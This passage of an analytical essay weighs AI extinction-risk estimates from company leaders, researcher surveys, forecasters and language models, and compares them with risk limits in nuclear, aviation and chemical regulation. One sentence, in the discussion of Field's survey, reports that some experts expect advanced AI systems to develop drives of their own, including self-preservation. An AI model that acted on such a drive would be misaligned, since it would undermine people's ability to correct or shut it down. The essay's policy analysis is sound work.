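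Defenders also argue that we can't avoid using some number. If slowing AI development for a year would halve the chance of a catastrophe, the value of the delay depends heavily on whether that chance is 20 percent or one in a billion. A government that refuses to estimate the chance will still either slow development or allow it to continue. Koessler and colleagues observe that developers likewise already decide implicitly how much risk to accept each time they develop or release a system.

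Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. Some measures, such as better security at AI companies, might pass both tests. A costly slowdown probably wouldn't, because it would be wasteful if the risk were tiny, though it might be essential if the risk were large. Officials need at least a rough idea of the probability to make decisions like that one.

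A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus gives a more modest defence in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that forecasts let the public track who predicts AI progress accurately and can be used alongside scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting milestones in AI progress, but the two sides disagree about whether someone who predicts such milestones well deserves more trust about extinction. I think they deserve a little more, since most routes to catastrophe pass through those milestones, but what happens afterwards is harder to predict.

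### What independent surveys found

We could put more weight on the leaders' probabilities if people who don't sell AI gave similar ones. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in the first survey gave a 5 percent chance that machines better than humans at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction.

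Later rounds used a different question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

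AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The report gives a median of 10 percent on the same question, double the earlier figure, and a mean of 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 26 percent of respondents gave at least 25 percent. Amodei's highest figure is also 25 percent, but it covers a broader event, things going "really, really badly".

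Only about a tenth of those invited to take the survey replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Small changes of wording also affect the answers a great deal. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2042, but a 50% chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. The two events sound nearly identical, and the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the framing of the extinction question inflated the danger. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

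AI researchers sound less alarmed when they aren't asked for a probability. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from mid-2024. The response rate was again low, at 7.6 percent. They asked each researcher what one thing worried them most about AI. About 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. Someone can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. But the result suggests that many researchers who give extinction a 5 or 10 percent chance don't treat that figure as they would a 10 percent chance of dying in surgery.

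Professional forecasters give much lower numbers than AI researchers. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on shorter-range questions) spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts gave 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid people for being persuasive.

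The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed a newer panel, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The survey asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI becomes only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. Hubinger gives more than 10 percent by 2036 to a far worse event, so he is much more pessimistic than this panel, even if AI advances as fast as he expects.

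| Year of survey | Respondents | Event | By | Median | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | No date | 5% | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* |
| 2022 | AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% | Kestin and Soares |
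| 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 10% | Portfolio |
| 2026 | Expert panel | Death of over a tenth of humanity, if AI progress is slow | 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 2026 | Expert panel | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) offers an explanation for why these disagreements last. He asked 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he contacted, how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. Although 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent thought people generally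 overstate those risks.

Experts who knew less about AI safety research tended to worry less, and Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism. But worry could equally lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The correlations were modest, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship programme.

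Field's participants barely changed their views after reading a short passage about AI risk. Newcomers seem easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares polled 89 people before and after an hour-long Harvard event at which Soares argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The median estimate rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. None of the ten self-described experts in the audience raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

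Agreement on a number can also be misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. Their figure matches the researchers' latest median, but the models were trained on text that discusses these estimates. People read the same discussions, so a hundred people who say 10 percent may represent far fewer than a hundred independent judgments.

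The surveys therefore partly support the leaders' numbers. Many researchers outside the companies take a risk of around 10 percent seriously, so Amodei's figures are hard to dismiss as eccentric. But the people with the best forecasting records give figures far below his, and the experts' views haven't converged after months of argument.

### Incentives to exaggerate and to understate

An AI executive can benefit from sounding alarmed about AI. Warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and admitting the danger may help a company attract worried researchers, as Anthropic attracted Coxon. Warnings can also build support for rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor think a high p(doom) has also become a way for people in the AI safety community to show commitment to the cause.

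Other incentives encourage leaders to state lower probabilities. Customers and investors may avoid a company whose chief executive expects disaster, and politicians may regulate it. If an AI system did cause great harm, the victims' lawyers would quote his warning as proof that he knew of the danger. Such pressures could explain the softened public language that Coxon described. But the law also gives companies a reason to disclose danger, since a company selling shares can get into legal trouble for hiding a serious risk from investors.

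Employees have mixed motives as well. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recorded interviews with 22 current and former staff of leading AI labs and has published twelve so far, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, called that absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative, since it recruited people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

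We can't add up the effects of these motives and correct a leader's estimate for them. The AI Impacts results count against the idea that marketing alone explains the high estimates, since most academics gain nothing from Anthropic's share price and many still give 10 percent. The academics have a different bias, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research.

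AI company leaders' candid estimates are useful as evidence partly because nobody enforces anything based on them. At present, a chief executive who says 25 percent faces no automatic consequence. Koessler and colleagues warn that if a figure above some limit could stop a product launch, companies would have a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and the subjectivity of the process would make that easy. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors.

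### Probabilities that depend on policy

On CNN, Amodei objected that an unconditional probability makes the future sound like a roll of the dice, when the danger depends on which path the industry takes. His objection is reasonable, because if everyone expects governments to act and therefore gives a low probability of catastrophe, governments may see the low number and decide not to act.

Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates the problem by comparing AI with an asteroid. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to prevent it, then judge how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such natural baseline, because it wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions. We can still compare two specific policies without knowing what would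 happen under no policy, so the commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, both under business as usual and with pragmatic mitigations. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 risks more than a 10 percent chance of such an outcome by 2030. With mitigations, only five remained above that level, including the risk from weapons and cyberattacks and the risk from concentration of power. Taken at face value, these answers mean that policy makes a large difference but still leaves serious danger.

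Individual researchers have also attached conditions to their estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70 percent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk at about 50 percent without giving a period. Williams's overall estimate might be lower than Irving's if he thinks a slowdown is likely.

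A conditional probability isn't necessarily an estimate of what a policy would achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress, but it didn't estimate the effect of slowing AI down by law. AI might improve slowly because of a technical barrier, and that world could be safer for reasons that no law would reproduce. To answer Amodei's objection, a forecaster would have to estimate what happens if a particular government or company adopts a particular policy.

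Amodei could do this for Anthropic by defining the catastrophe and the period, saying which measures make up the right path, and giving one probability with those measures and one without. Both probabilities would still be degrees of belief, with all the weaknesses that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But a reactor's accident frequency is conditional too, since it assumes that the operator maintains the pumps, which an inspector can check. If Amodei stated his conditions as precisely, outsiders could at least check whether the industry was meeting them.

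## Risk limits in nuclear power, aviation and chemical regulation

The third premise of the argument against AI developers is that society sets far lower risk limits for other dangerous technologies. Regulators of nuclear plants, airliners and chemicals do publish very low risk figures, several below one in a million. But the figures apply to different harms, and an operator who exceeds one isn't always breaking the law.

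### The US nuclear safety goals

When the US Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it told the regulator to ensure "adequate protection" of public health but did not define the term. For the next two decades, nobody knew how to calculate the likelihood of a reactor accident. Regulators required several independent barriers between the fuel and the public and made designers show that a plant could withstand a list of assumed accidents.

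The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 supplied a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Its engineers estimated the chance that a reactor's core would melt, then the chance that radioactive material would escape the containment building, then the illness and death that would follow. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) calls this method a fundamental shift in nuclear safety but points out that the study overlooked earthquakes and ageing equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, moved away from the study in 1979.

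In March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Within two months, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) advisory committee of outside experts urged it to adopt numerical safety goals. The NRC issued them in final form in August 1986 and hasn't changed them since, according to its August 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

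The 1986 policy contains two numerical objectives, both about individual risk:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

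Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these percentages into risks of 1 in 2 million per plant-year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 per plant-year for fatal cancer. These figures are based on about 1 in 2,000 Americans dying in an accident each year and about 1 in 500 dying of cancer (0.1 percent of 1 in 2,000 is 1 in 2 million).

The Commission chose 0.1 percent because it thought that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry about a risk that small. It added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant. The choice was a judgment, and others at the time proposed different limits. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed 1 in 100,000 a year for the most exposed neighbour, 20 times the Commission's figure for prompt death. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who worked for the electricity industry,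 proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 a year and a design target of 1 in 100 million.

### Core damage and large releases

The best-known nuclear figure, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, is for damage to the reactor core. Such an accident doesn't necessarily kill anyone, because most of the radioactive material can stay inside the containment building, as it did at Three Mile Island.

The Atomic Industrial Forum derived this figure from how often the country could tolerate another accident like Three Mile Island. It wanted such accidents to be several decades apart across all the reactors it expected to be running. If 100 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, core damage will occur at one of them about once a century on average. With 400 reactors, roughly the number operating worldwide today, it will occur about once every 25 years.

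Another reason the NRC's advisory committee did not choose a much lower frequency in 1980 was that it doubted anyone could demonstrate one with high confidence, given the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and several failures at once. The figure therefore partly reflects what engineers could prove. The Commission included it in a trial policy in 1983, left it out of the final policy in 1986, and in 1990 called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging its rules on accident prevention.

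The Commission also proposed in 1986 that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it had not defined "large". Its staff spent several years trying to write a definition. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the two health objectives, and the Commission let them stop working on it.

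From 1997 the staff used a narrower event, a "large early release", which happens before people nearby can evacuate, and set a guideline of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The staff used existing risk assessments to find a frequency that would meet the objective for prompt deaths. The result also fits the Commission's view that containment should fail in at most one core-damage accident in ten (1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000).

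None of these figures is a condition of a reactor's licence. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that the uncertainties were too large for the numbers to serve as licensing standards. Legally, the NRC presumes that a plant adequately protects the public if it complies with the regulations on design, testing and operation. It uses the safety goals to judge whether those regulations are strict enough for plants in general. In a 2000 paper, NRC staff wrote that the safety goal policy "was not a regulation, but influenced various regulatory actions".

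The benchmarks still affect individual plants in two ways. If the NRC wants to order an expensive improvement beyond what adequate protection requires, it must show a substantial gain in safety, and cutting core damage frequency by at least 1 in 10,000 a year clearly counts. A plant whose risk is already above the benchmark doesn't have to close, but if its operator asks to change the terms of its licence, the NRC expects the change not to increase the risk.

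The goals also leave out some important harms. The 1983 version excluded sabotage because the Commission saw no basis for measuring its probability, and the 1986 policy has no objective for contaminated land. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan showed how much the omission of land contamination matters, because it forced more than 100,000 people from their homes while radiation killed very few, if any. A majority of the advisory committee then wanted the NRC to explore giving economic damage a larger role. The Commission chose instead to update its cost-benefit guidance, and said that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory status as public health.

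In a sample of risk assessments completed by 1990, the calculated risks from American plants were below both health objectives. Calculated risks for newer designs are at least ten times lower than for plants now operating. Reactor designers have adopted a goal of at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage per reactor-year, which the Commission praised but declined to require.

Calculated accident risks can vary widely, though. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, compared the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which have the same design and owner. The original calculation made Watts Bar about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah. After recalculation, the ratio fell to two. The group also reports that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors has proved much less reliable in use than estimated in the risk assessments. The group campaigns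 for stricter regulation, so it had reason to pick striking examples, but a factor of 13 between near-identical plants is hard to explain by real differences in safety.

### What the accident record shows

The core damage benchmark is one of the few figures that we can compare with experience. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the benchmark rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect about two cases of core damage in that time. The major accidents damaged five reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three at Fukushima. The actual rate is therefore about 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the benchmark. Counting several smaller accidents in early and experimental reactors would raise it further.

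If we count accidents rather than reactors, there were three, or about one per 6,700 reactor-years. The tsunami that flooded Fukushima disabled cooling at three neighbouring reactors, so those meltdowns were not independent. A risk assessment that treated each reactor separately would have missed the danger of losing all three together. In 2008, the plant's owner had postponed measures against tsunamis.

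Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, when we would expect two at the benchmark rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, is weak evidence that the true rate is higher. If accidents happened independently at the benchmark rate, the chance of three or more would be about 32 percent. The United States has had one major core-damage accident in very roughly 5,000 reactor-years of commercial operation. At the benchmark rate, the chance of at least one in that time is about 39 percent.

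The record therefore fits both the benchmark and a rate several times higher. It mixes different designs, including a Soviet one that the NRC never licensed, and regulators have tightened their requirements after each accident. We can't check the newer designs' goal of 1 in 100,000 this way, because 20,000 reactor-years would probably pass without an accident even if the true rate were three times the goal.

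### The British limits for individuals

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) based its limits on individual risk to the public on risks that people already ran. In its 1988 document on nuclear power, it took 1 in 1,000 a year as about the highest risk of death that any substantial group of workers ordinarily accepted. It set the public's limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year, which was close to the average risk of dying in a road accident at the time. It treated 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable because people hardly notice everyday risks of that size. For new nuclear stations, it proposed a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year.

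Koessler and colleagues give the two outer figures per plant-year, citing Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. For someone who lives near one plant, a limit per plant-year is the same as a limit per year. But someone who lives near three plants, each imposing the maximum risk, would face a risk of 3 in 10,000 a year, so it matters whether a limit applies to each plant or to each person.

As in the United States, the numbers don't have the force of law. The law requires operators to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and inspectors use the numbers to decide how hard to press them.

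The British upper limit is 200 times the NRC's objective for prompt death, 5 in 10 million. The British figure is the level of risk above which a regulator would normally refuse to allow an activity, while the American figure describes how safe plants ought to be, so the ratio does not show that Britain tolerates 200 times as much nuclear risk. The closer British counterpart is the one in a million boundary, which is twice the American objective.

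In New Delhi, Stuart Russell quoted a figure of 1 in 10 million a year for the failure of a European nuclear plant. That is a thousand times stricter than the American core damage benchmark, and it makes sense only if "failure" means something much worse than a damaged core, such as a release that kills many people.

### Changes to US nuclear rules in 2025 and 2026

For about 50 years the NRC has regulated ordinary radiation exposure by setting maximum doses and requiring that exposure be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American counterpart of Britain's ALARP. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the scientific model behind it. On 15 July 2026 the agency published a proposal to drop ALARA from its regulations.

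The linear no-threshold model assumes that any dose of radiation adds some cancer risk and that half the dose adds half the risk. Scientists agree that high doses cause cancer. At low doses, it is much harder to tell which cancers the radiation caused, according to Pappas's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (2026). The order invited the NRC to consider a dose below which radiation would count as safe. The NRC decided that the evidence didn't support one and kept the linear model, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026).

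The dose limits are 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year for a worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) reports that the proposal would leave both limits unchanged, while Mondaq mentions "higher public dose and effluent thresholds". The two accounts may be compatible, because the proposal also revises what happens when an operator exceeds the public limit in certain circumstances. It would also let some workers receive planned doses above their usual limit.

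NRC chairman Ho Nieh defends the change in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), arguing that drivers would be confused if a road had a limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule requiring them to go as slowly as reasonably achievable. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, thinks ALARA was a fair idea but in practice forced companies to adopt ever stricter measures. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replies that without ALARA, companies will lose their incentive to keep doses down. In The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), he accuses the agency of exposing people to more radiation to save the industry money.

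How much this matters depends on the risk the dose limit alone permits. A 1996 Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper equates the public limit with a lifetime cancer risk of 3.5 in 1,000. Spread over 70 years, that is 5 in 100,000 a year, 25 times the agency's own objective for cancer deaths from a plant. The limit was tolerable partly because ALARA kept doses well below it. Nieh's speed-limit comparison therefore works better for a road where the limit is already safe than for one where it is high and most drivers go slower.

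The NRC answers that its dose limits are well below levels associated with health effects, and that the remaining rules and industry habits should keep exposures low. This may prove right for existing reactors, whose practices Nieh doesn't expect to change much. It is less certain for new reactors, because their designers could save money on shielding by allowing doses closer to the limit.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* recommends raising the public limit to 0.5 rem a year, five times the present one, on the grounds that the average American already receives 0.62 rem a year from all sources. Under the linear model, the new limit would allow a lifetime cancer risk of 17.5 in 1,000. The laboratory considers the present framework too conservative and would dispute that calculation. The NRC hasn't adopted the proposal.

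The public comment period closed on 31 August 2026, and the rule could take effect in early 2027. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). The NRC has also proposed changes to plant security and reactor licensing. The ALARA proposal concerns radiation doses, so it doesn't change the 1986 accident goals.

Nieh attributes the reforms to an urgent demand for electricity, partly from AI data centres. Guerra and Khlaaf object that the AI industry's demand has put regulators under pressure to abandon long-established safety principles without a tested replacement. AI is now one of the reasons for relaxing nuclear rules, which matters when those rules are used as a standard for AI.

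### One in a billion per flight-hour

The lowest of these limits applies to airliner design. US and European law requires that any failure condition that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely be "extremely improbable". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put this at about one in a billion per flight-hour in 1988, in non-binding guidance on how to comply with the rule.

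The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains the derivation in the guidance to its own version of the rule:

1. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight-hours from operational and airframe-related causes.
2. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about 10 percent of these accidents, or one per 10 million flight-hours.
3. A newly designed aircraft should do no worse, so all its catastrophic system failures together should stay below one per 10 million flight-hours.
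4. An aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, so each may use up a hundredth of that total.

The calculation is 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100, which gives one in a billion. EASA admits that the 100 is arbitrary. Without such a number, regulators couldn't tell whether an aircraft met the overall target until someone had analysed every system on it. Dividing the target let engineers check the rudder, for example, without waiting for an analysis of the engines.

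If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, the combined rate would be one catastrophic failure per million flight-hours, ten times the intended rate. In practice, many conditions are far less likely than the limit allows, which leaves some room for error.

The derivation starts from the accident rate that aircraft had already achieved. Nobody asked passengers how much risk they would accept, although they had shown by flying that they would put up with that rate. The limit is also much less strict for the whole aircraft than it first appears, because it applies to each failure condition separately and excludes most of the accidents in step 1, such as those in which a crew flies a working aircraft into a mountain.

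Manufacturers calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the failure rates of parts, much as nuclear engineers do, because nobody can test a new airliner for a billion hours. That would take one aircraft more than 114,000 years, and 5,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year about 67 years. In addition to the calculation, regulators require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

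The overall accident rate is much easier to measure. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade association, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, or roughly one in six million. This very good record reflects the combined work of designers, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, so it doesn't show that any particular failure condition meets the one in a billion limit.

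### How the Boeing 737 MAX got through

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A flight-control system called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time, then pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

Before calculating any probabilities, the manufacturer decides how severe each failure would be, and that severity determines the allowed probability. A "major" failure, which adds to the crew's workload without putting the aircraft in serious danger, may happen up to once in 100,000 flight-hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

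The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in 2019. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by making the aircraft's nose drop, but it hadn't simulated the sensor failure that would cause the drop. In the accidents, the same faulty sensor set off several other warnings, which the crews had to make sense of while struggling to control the aircraft. Boeing had also made MCAS much more powerful late in development. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how the system worked.

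By the time regulators grounded the MAX, it had crashed twice in roughly half a million flights, or somewhat more than a million flight-hours. That rate is over a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition, but well within the limit for a major one. Boeing may have correctly estimated how often the sensor would fail, but it misjudged the consequences of a failure.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying with a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later. In doing so, the FAA temporarily accepted a risk far above the one in a billion figure for an aircraft already in service.

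### Cancer risks from chemicals

Chemical regulators usually express risk over a lifetime, because their main concern is cancer from years of exposure. The regulation of benzene, an ingredient of petrol that causes leukaemia, shaped much of American law on the subject.

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the permitted level of benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. It argued that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so employers should reduce exposure as far as they feasibly could. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four justices that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free, and that OSHA must show that a risk is significant before regulating it.

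Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He left OSHA to decide where the boundary lay between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million. The agency has since treated a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life as significant.

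OSHA reissued the benzene limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time with a risk estimate. It expected about 95 extra leukaemia deaths for every 1,000 workers exposed at the old limit throughout their careers, and about ten at the new one. The new limit still leaves a risk ten times the level that OSHA calls significant, because the law also requires a limit to be feasible. Ten deaths per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career is about 1 in 4,500 a year, which would be in the middle band of the British scheme for workers.

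The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out its approach in a 1989 rule on benzene from industrial plants. A federal court had ruled two years earlier that the agency must decide what is safe before it considers cost, so the rule has two steps. The EPA first asks whether the most exposed person has a lifetime cancer risk of no more than about 1 in 10,000. It then tries to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million, and at this step it may consider cost and technical feasibility. Congress endorsed the approach when it amended the Clean Air Act in 1990.

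The EPA chose 1 in 10,000 by looking at other risks that people face and at its own past decisions, not by using a formula. It treated the figure as a presumption that other evidence could overturn, so its lifetime range is closer to the three British bands than to a single limit. The agency will usually act on a risk above 1 in 10,000 whatever the cost, and will usually take no action against a plant whose risk is below one in a million.

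We convert a lifetime risk to a yearly one by dividing it by the number of years of exposure, which the EPA assumes is 70. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1.4 in a million a year, and one in a million becomes about 1.4 in 100 million a year. Division is accurate enough for risks this small because, if the yearly risk is r, the exact risk over 70 years is 1 − (1 − r)⁷⁰, which is almost the same as 70r when r is tiny.

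The yearly figure of 1.4 in a million is an average, not the chance of dying this year, because cancer often appears decades after exposure and not every case is fatal. The EPA's estimate is also for someone who breathes the highest concentration near the plant for an entire lifetime, which hardly anyone does.

These risks are too small to observe. If 10,000 people lived beside a plant at the upper figure all their lives, the plant would cause about one cancer among them. Around 4,000 would develop cancer anyway, based on Texas Public Radio's report that 40 percent of Americans do. Regulators can measure the concentration of benzene at the fence, but they have to estimate the cancer risk from studies of workers and animals exposed to much higher doses.

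The NRC's radiation rules and the EPA's clean-air rules both aim to prevent cancer, but the NRC's public dose limit corresponds to a lifetime risk 35 times the EPA's upper figure. The agencies apply their numbers differently. The NRC's limit was a ceiling for a single facility, which ALARA required to keep doses as far below it as reasonably achievable, whereas the EPA uses its figure as a starting point for deciding what a clean-air rule should require. This difference will justify less of the gap once ALARA is removed.

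### What agencies actually regulated

Official limits may not reflect what agencies do, so in 1987 Curtis Travis and four colleagues reviewed 132 federal decisions on cancer-causing chemicals. Their paper, *Cancer Risk Management*, compared the estimated risk before regulation with whether the agency had acted.

Agencies acted on every chemical whose lifetime risk to an exposed person was above about 4 in 1,000. With one exception, they left alone every chemical whose risk was below one in a million. Between those levels, they tended to regulate if saving a life would cost less than about $2 million, and not to if it would cost more.

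The number of people exposed also mattered. When a chemical threatened only a small group, agencies never acted on a lifetime risk below 1 in 10,000 and always acted on one above 4 in 1,000. When the entire population was exposed, they applied a much stricter standard and always acted on a risk above about 3 in 10,000. Regulators evidently cared about the total number of deaths even when the official measure was the risk to one person, which a limit stated only as individual risk does not show.

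The study covers only chemicals that agencies chose to assess, so a dangerous substance that nobody examined would be missing from the data. The decisions also predate the EPA's 1989 rule. Still, the risk that agencies always acted on was more than a thousand times the risk that they almost always ignored. Converted to yearly figures, the two risks are about 6 in 100,000 and 1.4 in 100 million.

### The limits side by side

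| Limit | Number | Unit | Derived from | Legal force | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear: prompt death of a neighbour | 5 in 10 million | Per plant-year | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | Policy goal | Calculated risks are lower |
| US nuclear: core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor-year | Tolerable gap between accidents; what engineers could demonstrate | Benchmark | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 6,700 worldwide |
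| US nuclear: large early release | 1 in 100,000 | Per reactor-year | The goal for prompt deaths | Benchmark | Mostly calculated |
| US radiation: public dose | 5 in 100,000 (converted from 0.1 rem) | Cancer risk per person per year | Linear model of cancer risk, used for the conversion | Binding dose limit | ALARA has kept doses lower |
| UK: death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below one in a million | Per person per year | Risks that workers and the public already ran | Guidance under a binding duty to reduce risk | Most industries do far better |
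| Airliners: catastrophic failure condition | One in a billion | Per flight-hour, for each condition | Past accident rate, divided among 100 conditions | Guidance under a binding rule | Over one in a million for MCAS on the 737 MAX |
| US air pollution: cancer in the most exposed person | 1 in 10,000, aiming for one in a million | Per lifetime | Other risks and past decisions | Presumption within binding rules | Too small to observe |

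The limits differ widely between industries, even in similar units. For a member of the public, the British upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 70 times the EPA's figure of 1.4 in a million, and the American radiation limit lies between them. Part of the gap exists because some figures are levels above which regulators refuse a risk, while others are targets. The rest arose because each regulator started from a risk that people already faced in its own field, such as road accidents in Britain or past crashes in aviation.

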